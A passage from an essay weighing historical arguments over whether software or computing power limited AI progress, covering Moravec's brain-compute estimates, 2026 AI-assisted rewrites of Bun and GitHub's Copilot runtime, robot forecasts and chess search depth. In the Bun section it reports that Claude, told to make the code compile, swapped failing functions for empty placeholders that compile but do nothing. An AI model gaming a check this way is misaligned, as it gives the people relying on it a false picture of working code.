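Bostrom replied that the argument worked at best against classical AI, in which people write the program's rules, and even then only partly, because classical AI was still making some progress. The argument might not apply to a system modelled on the brain. Neurons are unreliable and somewhat haphazardly organised, yet the brain works well in a wide range of circumstances, so a program that used the same methods might tolerate errors too. In his original article, Bostrom had added that such a system would start with a toddler's ability to learn and that people would then have to educate it, rather than write it in its finished form.

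Educating the system is a better answer to Lanier than tolerating errors. A program that only has to learn can be much shorter than one that contains everything an adult knows, which leaves fewer places for mistakes. A brain can lose single neurons without much harm, but Lanier was worried about mistakes in the design. If programmers copy the brain's learning rule incorrectly, every simulated neuron has the same fault, so having billions of them doesn't help.

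Bostrom conceded that the software problem seemed harder than getting enough computing power or giving a machine senses and limbs. His only objection was that Ravetz had given no compelling reason to think it would stay unsolved for fifty years.

### Kurzweil's six-year doubling

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, disputed Lanier's account of ordinary software. He said that the programs that land aircraft or monitor patients in intensive care are complex but hardly ever break down, and that he knew of no crash caused by automatic landing software. He attributed slow response times to users' demands for more functions, and suggested that anyone who preferred older software try working on a fifteen-year-old computer. The landing and monitoring programs are fair counterexamples to the idea that complex software must be unreliable. But Lanier had allowed that people could approximate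 reliability "at great expense", and landing an aircraft is a much better-defined job than general AI.

Kurzweil also claimed that software productivity was growing exponentially, doubling about every six years. His evidence was his own forty years of developing software. His teams of three or four people now achieved in a few months what a dozen or more had needed a year or more to do 25 years before. A dozen people working for a year is 144 person-months, while three people for three months, or four for four, is 9 to 16. Productivity had therefore risen about 9- to 16-fold, which means a doubling every six to eight years.

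The figure fits Kurzweil's recollection, but he offered no other basis for it. He didn't say how he had judged the old and new projects comparable, and one comparison between two dates fits linear growth as well as exponential growth. Lanier had already asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit his curves. Kurzweil replied that he had dozens of graphs and that more data only made the trends clearer, but his examples were calculating devices, and he cited no such data for programming.

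He compared two speech-recognition products. In 1985, a $5,000 program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not handle continuous speech. In 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could handle continuous speech. But the later program also ran on far faster computers and sold to a much larger market, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from better programming.

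Even if programmers' productivity did double every six years, that was slow compared with computing power per dollar, which Kurzweil thought doubled every year. Over 24 years, computing power per dollar would grow by a factor of about 16 million and productivity by a factor of 16. Kurzweil accepted that software would lag. He expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware to emulate a brain by 2020, but did not expect the software until about 2030.

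Kurzweil's better argument was that nobody had to design general AI from scratch, because people could copy the brain's design. Lloyd Watts, for example, had built software models of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. When he used them to process sound before it reached a speech recogniser, the recogniser could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier recognisers could not do. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years.

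He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly small. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, and he estimated its useful content, without the repetitions, at 23 million, less than Microsoft Word. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and by his estimate a list of them would take a million times more information than the genome contains. The genes must therefore specify a process that starts partly at random and organises itself as the person gains experience, rather than each individual connection. At 40 characters to a line, 23 million bytes is fewer than 600,000 lines of code, and programmers had already written longer programs.

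The byte count leaves out the cell, which supplies the chemistry that turns genes into a brain, so the equivalent program could be larger. A short program can also be very hard to find. Kurzweil's argument is a good reply to the claim that general AI is too big to write, but it doesn't answer McCarthy's complaint that nobody knew what to write.

### Short programs with many parameters

Later AI systems avoided most of the difficulty in roughly the way Bostrom and Kurzweil had suggested, though their designers relied much less on detailed models of the brain. People can write the core of a language model's training program in a few hundred lines, while the trained network may have hundreds of billions of parameters. Mitchell's web-page classifier, with its 200,000 estimated numbers, already worked this way on a small scale.

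AI companies also need a great deal of ordinary software to prepare the text and coordinate thousands of processors, and Lanier's complaints apply to that software as much as to any other. But a network can learn ten times as many facts without needing ten times as much code, whereas Lenat's staff had to write every additional rule in Cyc by hand. The argument that the software would become too unwieldy was therefore reasonable against Cyc but mistaken about AI in general.

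### The rewrites of 2026

AI has since provided evidence on a separate question, whether large software is intrinsically unwieldy. Rewriting a big program in another programming language used to be notoriously risky. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite estimated at nine months could take two years or more, because other programmers kept adding features to the old version that the new one then had to match.

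In May 2026 Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he wanted the change because Zig required programmers to release memory at the right moment, and their mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes.

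Sumner directed up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for errors in the resulting code without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another then made the corrections. The complete code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies worked through in the same way. They continued until the new version passed Bun's existing tests, which include more than a million separate checks. The computation cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that the work would have taken three engineers a year, and said that his team would never have done it.

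The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which the team has since corrected. In one test of 2,000 consecutive jobs, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609. The program also became about a fifth smaller and a few percent faster. These changes are the reverse of the bloat Lanier described. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he had an interest in the result. But Willison (2026) found the Rust version in a copy of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, so it was already in use on a very large number of machines.

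Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, was the harshest critic. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he admitted that he hadn't thought the technology was ready and that Sumner had succeeded. But he asked how tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code could show that a million new lines, which no person had fully reviewed, were correct. He also said that the work to reduce Bun's size had nothing to do with the change of language. His question about the tests is a good one, because passing them shows only that the new program does what the old one did in the cases they cover, and they missed the 19 new bugs. Several of those bugs came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which is the brittleness that Lanier complained of.

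GitHub also used AI to move the program behind its Copilot coding agent to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says the job was not affordable before AI agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), it took about 14.5 weeks, in 128 separately submitted changes with human review, while GitHub kept releasing new versions.

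Translating a program is easier than writing a new one, because the old version already defines what the new one should do. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product that had no earlier version to copy. Three engineers directed the company's coding agent, and after five months the project had about a million lines, including documentation and internal tools. But five months is too short to show how such code ages, and Lanier's complaint was mainly about old code.

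These projects make it hard to argue that software of this size is inherently unmanageable. Much of the difficulty was the cost of skilled labour, which kept people from undoing old decisions. Sumner remarks that until very recently the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun. His estimate implies that one engineer did about a hundred times as much per day as engineers working by hand, whereas Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every six years would have predicted an 18-fold gain between 2001 and 2026. But translating code with a thorough set of tests is an especially favourable task, so the hundredfold figure is weak evidence about programming in general.

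Lanier's trade-off has also held up poorly. Neural networks, directed by engineers, have now rewritten large programs on which other software depends, which is close to what Lanier thought his colleagues were wrong to expect. But the networks had to exist before they could rewrite anything, so the rewrites don't explain how people first got past the software obstacle. People got past it because the programs used to train the networks were short.

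Learned systems are also unreliable, but when they fail they usually produce something plausible and wrong, whereas a brittle program stops. When Sumner told Claude to get all of Bun's parts to compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing. He couldn't fix this by finding a faulty line in Claude, because no person wrote the parameters that produced the behaviour. He changed the instructions and had the reviewing copies of Claude reject such workarounds. He still relied on the compiler and the tests, both conventional programs, to catch what the reviewers missed.

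This unreliability limits what people can safely leave to such a system. It is a weaker objection to the possibility of general AI, because general AI has to solve the range of problems that people can, and people also make mistakes.

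## The case that computing power set the pace

Moravec agreed that people had to write the programs, but he thought they would find workable ones once their computers were fast enough to run them. In his view, AI researchers had spent thirty years trying to match a human brain with machines about as powerful as an insect's brain. He supported this with an estimate of how much computing a brain does and a history of the computers AI laboratories had.

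### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec began with the retina because people understood its function, whereas nobody could count the useful operations in a whole brain. The retina contains a thin layer of nerve circuits that detect edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image. The circuits make about ten detections per second in each region, or 10 million per second in total. Robot vision programs also detect edges and motion, and in 2003 Moravec estimated that a well-written program needed a few hundred instructions per detection. He concluded that a computer would need more than 1,000 MIPS to do the retina's job.

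Moravec then scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by weight. His 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* gave the weight of the retina's processing circuits as 0.02 gram. If those circuits do the work of 1,000 MIPS, that is 50,000 MIPS per gram, so a 1,500-gram brain does the work of 75 million MIPS, which he rounded to almost 100 million. By this estimate, a 1,000-MIPS PC of 2003 was about 100,000 times too weak to match the brain.

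The estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina is rough. It fits the 100 instructions per detection that Moravec had assumed in the 1990s, but a few hundred instructions per detection would raise it to 2,000 MIPS or more. Still, an error of two or three times hardly matters when the shortfall is 100,000-fold. If computing power doubles every year, a threefold error moves the date by less than two years.

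The assumption that the rest of the brain computes as much per gram as the retina matters far more, and Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation". Moravec (2004) recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his estimate had already changed twice. In the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 1 million MIPS. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10 million. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 million. Even the lowest estimate was a million times the speed of the computers in AI laboratories at the time.

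Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, tried to check his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Ordinary chess programs need about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov were nearly equal, the figures agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec found plausible. The check adds very little, because he had no separate evidence for that fraction. If Deep Blue had matched Kasparov with a hundredth of the computing power, Moravec could have found a three-thousandth plausible instead.

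### Sandberg's objections and Bostrom's range

Sandberg raised several objections to the estimate in the same 1998 discussion in which Hanson questioned Moravec. He said a processor's MIPS rating depends heavily on its design and the test used. Moravec answered that the standard tests he relied on usually agreed to within a factor of two.

Sandberg was more worried that the retina might be a poor sample of the brain. It is highly optimised, repetitive and flat, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. Moravec replied that extrapolating from the retina could either overestimate or underestimate the brain's computing power. The retina has to be thin and transparent, so evolution may have packed more computing into it than into other tissue. But the same constraint may have ruled out better designs that the rest of the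 brain could use.

Sandberg also preferred to scale up from the retina to the brain by number of neurons rather than by volume. By his count, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, although it is about 100,000 times as large. At 1,000 MIPS per retina, his ratios give 1 million to 10 million MIPS for the brain, which would make Moravec's figure 10 to 100 times too large. Sandberg mistakenly wrote that it might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. Moravec defended volume by arguing that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two half the size, using the same amount of material and energy, so he would expect a large neuron to do more computing than a small one.

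Sandberg based his own estimate on the cortex. He divided its 30 billion neurons into groups of about 100 that each represent a single state, and rounded the number of groups to 10⁸. If each group connects to 1 percent of the others, there are 10¹⁴ connections. At 100 signals per second on each connection, and one instruction per signal, a computer would need 10¹⁶ instructions per second, or 10¹⁰ MIPS, which is a hundred times Moravec's figure.

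Moravec said that what matters in measuring computation is the final result, "not the fuss in doing it", so he did not think counting signals was useful. For example, a pocket calculator switches a great many transistors to add two numbers. A computer that simulated each transistor would need thousands of instructions to do an addition it could otherwise do in one. But only someone who knows that the calculator is adding can take this shortcut. People knew what the retina's circuits did but did not know this about most of the cortex.

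Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used both kinds of estimate. For the upper end he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. For the lower end he took Moravec's 10¹⁴. He gave the same range in his *Futures* article as 100 million to 100 billion MIPS. He thought the true figure could not be much above this range but might be well below the top of it, because large groups of neurons often fire together to make one signal stand out from the noise. In 2005 he added that a similar calculation based on the early stages of hearing agreed with Moravec's. This is useful support for Moravec's figure, but hearing, like sight, is a sense, and the doubt was about the rest of the brain.

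Bostrom explains that his lower figure applies only if people can write efficient substitutes for groups of about a thousand neurons. If they don't understand the groups well enough to do that, they have to simulate every neuron, which takes a thousand times as much computing and gives his higher figure. The speed required therefore depends on how much the programmers know, which connects the dispute about speed with the one about programs. McCarthy could accept this and add that a still deeper understanding would bring the figure down to what an old computer could manage.

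Moravec (2000) partly agreed, writing in *Ripples and Puddles* that programs which reproduced human intelligence in a highly abstract way might be possible on existing computers. But people have to search through more possibilities to find a more abstract design. He thought that finding the most efficient programs could be "superhumanly difficult", and that even those might need many times the power of a PC. His estimate gives the computing speed people would need if they understood the brain about as well as they understood the retina, so it doesn't refute the strong form of the programming claim. If Bostrom's range is right, a PC of 2003 fell short of that speed by a factor of between 100,000 and 100 million.

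### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec (1998) argued in *Power and Presence* that computing power in general grew about a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS because budgets shrank. In the mid-1960s, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik had made the American government generous, AI researchers used computers that cost $10 million. They could afford $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and $10,000 machines in the late 1980s. The price of computing power fell about as fast as these budgets, so each new machine was much cheaper than the last but hardly any faster.

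AI researchers worked with about 1 MIPS of computing power from the 1970s until 1990, because laboratories used falling prices to buy more computers instead of faster ones. For most of the 1970s they used the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. The Vax computers that many groups bought in the early 1980s ran at 1 MIPS, and so did the Sun-3 workstations that individual researchers had on their desks a few years later. By 1990 nearly every researcher had a computer and 1 MIPS cost only $1,000, so there was little reason to buy cheaper machines. Laboratories then spent their money on faster ones, and by 1998 an AI program could use about 500 MIPS.

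Moravec told Hanson that AI researchers had used slow computers mainly because they never had the money for a supercomputer, and to a lesser extent because they believed 1 MIPS was enough. Supercomputers were also uneconomical for robotics, since time on one cost at least $500 an hour and a computer that drove a vehicle could at best replace a driver who earned perhaps $10 an hour. Some groups tried to build cheap special-purpose machines for vision, but these took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers could do the same work for less.

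In the 1990s, robots and AI programs began to work. Moravec recalled that the mobile robots of the 1980s could not reliably cross a room. In 1995 the experimental vehicle Navlab V crossed the United States from Washington to San Diego, driving itself more than 95 percent of the way. Programs began to read printed text and take dictation. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, and would have needed nearly five years at 1 MIPS. This result is a difficulty for McCarthy's side, because proving theorems is abstract reasoning, where speed supposedly mattered least.

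The timing fits Moravec's account well, but programs also improved over the same years, including Moravec's own. He had wanted his robots to build three-dimensional maps, which take about a thousand times as much data as flat ones, and for years this seemed out of reach. In 1992 he found shortcuts that cut the computing a hundredfold, a gain equal to nearly seven years of computers doubling in speed every year. Navlab V drove across a continent using a 25-MIPS laptop, although Moravec's 1998 paper put the power needed to follow roads at 100 MIPS. That laptop was only 25 times as fast as the computers of the 1980s, so it is hard to believe that speed alone made the difference.

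### Why reasoning looked cheap

McCarthy had supervised Moravec's doctoral work at Stanford, where Moravec was trying to make a robot see. Moravec recalled McCarthy joking that AI needed the breakthroughs of two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec soon found that the laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, was far too slow even for simple vision with two cameras.

He thought that comparing the first computers with the thousands of clerks they replaced had misled people about how powerful the machines were, because people are extremely bad at arithmetic and achieve only a tiny fraction of what their neurons could do. Tens of billions of neurons work to process about one digit a second. If an engineer could rewire the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would be a million times faster than a 1-MIPS computer.

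Early AI programs had the same bias. Their designers copied the steps people notice themselves taking when they prove a theorem or choose a move. These steps are few and need little computing, but the unnoticed perception underlying them needs much more. Moravec told Hanson that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". In *Ripples and Puddles*, he wrote that the belief that computers were fast enough was plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes every second. A 1-MIPS computer that receives one megabyte per second can run only one instruction per byte, but detecting a single edge takes a hundred or more.

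This argument is close to decisive for sight and hearing, but it settles less about general AI, because a machine could read and type without seeing anything. Moravec answered that most human intelligence, including what feels like intuition, depends on unconscious processes, and that a reasoning program without them would never acquire common sense. He had good evidence that vision takes a lot of computing power, but he mostly assumed that the rest of unconscious thought does too.

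### Whether to fire researchers and buy computers

Hanson tested the theory by asking what it implied about budgets. If progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed up progress by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Hanson asked whether Moravec endorsed this. If progress depended instead on the fastest computer that any AI researcher could use, Moravec needed to show how fast that computer had been between 1960 and 1990.

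Moravec answered that giving 1 percent of AI sites the equipment of the other 99 percent would have multiplied their computing power by a hundred, a gain of about seven years. He added that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson replied that by Moravec's logic this would still have been worthwhile, because 1 percent of the researchers with a tenth of the money would each have had ten times as much as before.

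Moravec then conceded part of the point. He was sure that "other bottlenecks would come to the fore" if someone gave a few researchers 100 million MIPS overnight. He maintained only that computing power set the pace under the circumstances at the time.

A few days later he put his intuition into a simple model. He assumed that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that a workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, that general AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, each with a workstation, general AI arrives in year 20, when an ordinary workstation is fast enough. If the funder fires half of them and doubles the computing power of the rest, it arrives in year 19. With 125 researchers and eight times the computing power each, it arrives in year 17, and with ten researchers, each with a supercomputer costing $10 million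 a year, in year 14.

Firing 99 percent of the researchers therefore brings the date forward by only six years, because the steady doubling of computing power soon overtakes anything that money can buy. That helps to explain why Moravec was content to keep "hacking patiently" and did not campaign for a crash programme. But the model can't show that computing power set the pace, because he assumed that the remaining researchers would make all the necessary discoveries in time. With that assumption, the date depends only on when the computer is fast enough.

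Moravec doubted that ten researchers would be enough. Many contributions depend on luck, he wrote, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson pointed out that the model lacked the number of trials needed, the cost of each, and how the rate of successful trials depends on researchers and computers. Nobody in the exchange had those numbers. Without them, Hanson noted, one could equally conclude that all research should stop until the hardware was cheap, and that funders should then hire millions of researchers at once. By admitting that ten researchers would be too few, Moravec accepted that finding the programs takes a lot of human work. The two sides differed over how much of that work would remain when the computers were ready.

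### Why Moravec expected the programs to follow

Part of his answer was that faster computers let machines do some of the programmers' work. At 1 MIPS, he wrote in his 1998 paper, the best vision programs were carefully tuned by hand. At 100 MIPS, programs evaluated so many possibilities, with so many adjustable parameters, that a learning procedure set the parameters better than an overburdened programmer could. Programs that read printed text had changed similarly. In the late 1980s, on 10-MIPS computers, they used hand-made detectors for the parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best learned everything from examples.

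He expected this to continue. Large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the training once, and the manufacturer would copy the result into every robot. This is the best part of his case because it explains how speed could relieve a shortage of programming knowledge, while the rest mostly shows that speed was necessary. AI companies now train large models in much the same way.

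For the rest, he relied on trial and error. Evolution had produced human intelligence through small steps, each of which helped an animal survive, so he reasoned that engineers must also have a path of small steps that never required a great idea. Companies would follow it because each step would produce something they could sell. Sales of floor-cleaning robots, for example, would fund the development of robots with arms. He also used evolution to estimate how long this would take. Animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, and robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that rate, engineers would need about 35 years to match the remaining 350 million years of evolution.

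Moravec estimated that evolution made no more than about 10¹⁸ trials, including failures, and regarded this number as feasible. A million robots, each trying something new every second, would need about 30,000 years to match it. Engineers would therefore have to take far larger steps than evolution did. Moravec thought they did, but larger steps require insight, which the programming side said was missing. An industry also wouldn't necessarily follow a path to human-like intelligence just because one exists. Most animal lineages never led to anything like human intelligence, and companies that sell whatever works might likewise have stopped at very good vacuum cleaners.

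Duch, who had brought up the Fifth Generation project, objected that speed was necessary but that the right structure was too. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, whereas AI's computers had been about a hundred million times too weak. This is a good argument that a machine can be too small, but not that a large one will be intelligent. Bostrom observed that whales and dolphins have much bigger cortices than people do, yet lack human-level abstract thought and language. He suspected that the difference in design was simple. Engineers would still have to find that difference, even if it is simple.

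### The forecasts and what happened

The hardware forecasts were good. Bostrom calculated in 1998 that the fastest supercomputer would pass Moravec's 100 million MIPS between 2004 and 2008, and IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 260 million in 2005. Moravec predicted in 1998 that home computers would have 100 million MIPS before 2030. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, the essayist Gwern (2026) calls the 1988 version of Moravec's forecast "remarkably accurate", but that version set a target of 10 million MIPS for $1,000 by the 2030s, a tenth of his 1998 figure.

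Bostrom also noted in 2005 that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, although the hardware had arrived by Moravec's measure. This was consistent with Moravec's prediction that AI would have to wait until such computing power was cheap, because nobody would use a rare supercomputer to imitate one human being when people were so plentiful. It does rule out the idea that intelligence appears as soon as some computer is fast enough, but Moravec had never claimed that.

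His forecasts for robots were much less successful. In 2003 he expected four generations of "universal robots", each of which he compared to an animal:

| Generation | Computing power | Expected | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 10,000 MIPS | 2020 | Does almost any simple chore, exactly as programmed |
| Mouse | 300,000 MIPS | about 2033 | Learns from success and failure |
| Monkey | 10 million MIPS | about 2043 | Rehearses tasks in a mental simulation |
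| Human | 300 million MIPS | by about 2053 | Reasons abstractly |

Moravec repeatedly changed his predicted date for the first generation of robots. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he wrote that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make reptile-like robots possible. Computing power grew that much on schedule, but the robots did not appear. In 1999 he expected them by 2010, with 5,000 MIPS, and in 2003 he expected them perhaps by 2020, with 10,000 MIPS. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), a revision of his 1999 article, returned to 2010 but raised the requirement to 20,000 MIPS.

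He also raised the requirement for a simpler robot that could find its way reliably around an unfamiliar building. In 1999 and 2003 he said this took the brainpower of a guppy, which he put at about 1,000 MIPS, the speed of a good PC. By 2008 home computers had reached 10,000 MIPS, and he had raised his estimate for the guppy to 10,000 MIPS. He had also changed the weight he gave for its brain, from 0.01 gram in the 2003 article to 0.1 gram. If the power required goes up whenever computers get faster, no failure can count against the theory.

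In 2026 robots that do household chores are only just coming onto the market. Novinky's *Americký startup nabízí humanoidní roboty na domácí úklid* (2026) describes a San Francisco company, Tau Robotics, that charges $30 an hour for a humanoid robot that vacuums, mops and takes out the rubbish. Experts quoted in CBS News's *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) said wider adoption would take years. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, but theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. Moravec had imagined that robots would eventually be in hundreds of millions of homes. His 2003 forecast for the first generation was at least six years too early, and his 1999 forecast was at least sixteen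 years too early.

He said in 1999 that he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skill once they had enough computing power to match the whole brain, because brains must then have some fundamental ability that computers lack. Simple chores come close to meeting this condition, since home computers reached his lizard level around 2008 and competent household robots did not follow for well over a decade. But he may only have set the level too low. If Sandberg's figure for the brain is right, every level on the scale should be a hundred times higher, which puts a lizard at 1 million MIPS. The comparison with lizards was also arbitrary, since lizards don't do household chores. The delay is strong evidence against his dates and his figures for robots, but weaker evidence against the claim that computing power set the pace, because a lack of computing power could still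 have delayed the robots.

Moravec was most clearly wrong about the order in which machines would gain abilities. He expected them to master perception and movement first and abstract reasoning last, and in 2000 he thought reasoning programs would lack comprehensive verbal common sense for decades more. Instead, language models could write, program and prove theorems while robots were still learning to tidy a room. This fits his observation that perception and movement are harder for machines than they look, but it counts against his belief that machines would have to master them before acquiring common sense.

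Moravec was also wrong about what kind of program would produce advanced AI. In 1998 he told Sandberg that more specialised designs seemed "much superior" to neural networks for robots, because the brain, unlike computers, was stuck with slow components. In July 2026 the Chinese news site Huxiu reported on an interview in which Moravec said AI was broadly on the course he had predicted. But he admitted that he had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people programmed for particular functions, and had not foreseen that neural networks would develop their abilities from data.

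## Why game-playing programs improved with faster computers

Chess programs got stronger as computers got faster, which nobody in the debate disputed. Moravec counted this as support for his theory, while McCarthy thought it showed how little anybody understood about playing chess. Judging between them requires knowing how a program turns speed into better moves.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

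Programmers call the rule behind game-tree search minimax, because one side tries to maximise the score and the other to minimise it. Suppose White has two possible moves, A and B, and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the six resulting positions from White's point of view:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value to White |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 10, 12 | 10 |
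| B | 5, 20, 8 | 5 |

If White plays A, Black will choose the reply that leaves White with a score of 10, and if White plays B, the reply that leaves 5. White should therefore play A, even though the highest score in the table comes after B. In a deeper tree, the program works backwards from the last positions, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

Much of this work is unnecessary. Once the program knows that A is worth 10 and finds a reply to B that leaves White with only 5, it can drop B without looking at the other two replies. Black can already make B worse than A for White, and the other replies could only lower B's value further. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the value of the best move. Koller and Biermann, who give a similar example in the National Research Council's volume, report that it let Arthur Samuel's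 early checkers program look almost twice as many steps ahead.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had started with B, it would have found a value of 5 and then saved nothing on A, because all three replies to A leave White with more than 5 and it would have had to check each one.

### How much depth a faster computer buys

Programmers measure search depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. If each position has *b* legal moves, a search to depth *d* reaches about *b*^*d* positions. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a search reaches about 1,200 positions at two plies, about 1.5 million at four and more than 2 trillion at eight.

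With the best possible move order, pruning reduces this to roughly *b*^(*d*/2). To be sure that a position is worth exactly 10 to White, the program must show that White can get at least 10 and that Black can prevent anything more. For the first, it has to examine one good move at each of White's turns and every reply at each of Black's, and for the second, every move by White and one good reply to each. In both cases it has to consider all 35 moves at only half of the plies. At eight plies, the two together come to about 3 million positions.

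A computer *k* times faster can search log *k* / log *b* plies deeper without pruning, where *b* is the number of moves available in each position, and twice that with ideal pruning. For *b* = 35, a computer ten times faster adds 0.65 of a ply without pruning and 1.3 plies with it, while one a thousand times faster adds 1.9 and 3.9 plies. Pruning can cut the work of an eight-ply search by a factor of about 750,000, far more than the gain from a computer a thousand times faster. Real programs never order their moves perfectly, as ideal pruning requires, but Koller and Biermann credit pruning and related methods with making searches hundreds or thousands of times faster.

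Once programmers had these methods, search depth depended mostly on speed. Brooks wrote that the essential ideas of Deep Blue were already in MacHack, a 1965 program that could process only a few thousand moves per second. Deep Blue could process 200 million, tens of thousands of times as many. A tournament player has about three minutes per move. In that time, a program with ideal pruning could search about 7 plies at 3,000 positions per second and about 13 at Deep Blue's speed.

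Programmers did not at first expect searching everything to be the best use of this speed. According to Koller and Biermann, many chess programs of the 1970s imitated people by following a few promising lines very far. Then David Slate, Larry Atkin and their colleagues at Northwestern University wrote a program that examined every line to the same depth, and it won the annual computer tournament repeatedly. Such a program makes no mistakes within that depth, whereas a selective program occasionally overlooks something, and one oversight usually loses the game.

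### What another ply is worth

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player with an advantage of *D* points should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of the available points, counting a draw as half. An advantage of 200 points means a score of about 76 percent.

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had his chess program play itself to measure how much searching deeper improved its play. He and Joe Condon had built a special chess computer, Belle, which by 1980 examined 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. In 1982 Thompson reported on matches in which one copy of Belle searched a ply deeper than the other. The extra ply added an average of 246 rating points at depths of 3 to 8 plies. In a second experiment in 1983, he and Condon found an average gain of 217 points at 4 to 9 plies.

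Others repeated the experiment with their own programs and found that each extra ply added about 200 points. The gain seemed to shrink very little with depth, which surprised researchers, because most people would expect the fifth ply to matter more than the ninth. Hitech's developers also tested Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge. An extra ply added 232 points for Lotech but only 195 for Hitech, as one would expect if search makes up for missing knowledge.

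These numbers are much less certain than they look because the matches were short. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, pointed out that Thompson had played only 20 games per match and the Hitech team only 16. A score of 15 out of 20 suggests an advantage of about 190 points, but by Heinz's method the true advantage could be from about 40 to 480. The difference between Hitech and Lotech could easily be due to chance.

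Heinz estimated that a match needed at least 1,000 games. He used Fritz 6, a commercial program that ran on ordinary PCs, and played 14,650 games between versions that differed by one ply:

| Depths in plies | Advantage in Elo points | Games the deeper version won | Draws | Games it lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 159 | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| 7 against 6 | 169 | 55% | 36% | 10% |
| 8 against 7 | 137 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
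| 9 against 8 | 118 | 44% | 45% | 11% |
| 10 against 9 | 112 | 41% | 48% | 10% |
| 11 against 10 | 101 | 38% | 51% | 10% |
| 12 against 11 | 84 | 36% | 52% | 12% |

The value of an extra ply fell by half as both versions searched further. Heinz claimed 95 percent confidence that the gains were smaller at greater depths, and Haworth, who recalculated the statistics, found the evidence even stronger. The deeper-searching version won less often because more games were drawn, not because it lost more often. This is what one would expect if both versions were making fewer mistakes that the other could punish.

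*Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) noted that extra plies had also been shown to bring shrinking benefits in Othello and checkers. Guid and Bratko later studied more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the benefit of extra search depended partly on how well the program scored positions, so the value of a faster computer depends partly on the program's chess knowledge.

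*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019. (This is Neil Thompson of MIT, not the builder of Belle.) Computing power grew by a factor of 100 million, and each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. The Deep Blue team had used a similar figure, 200 points, to plan the hardware they would need against Kasparov. Each equal gain in strength required several times as much computing power, and chess programs improved so steadily because the computer industry kept supplying it.

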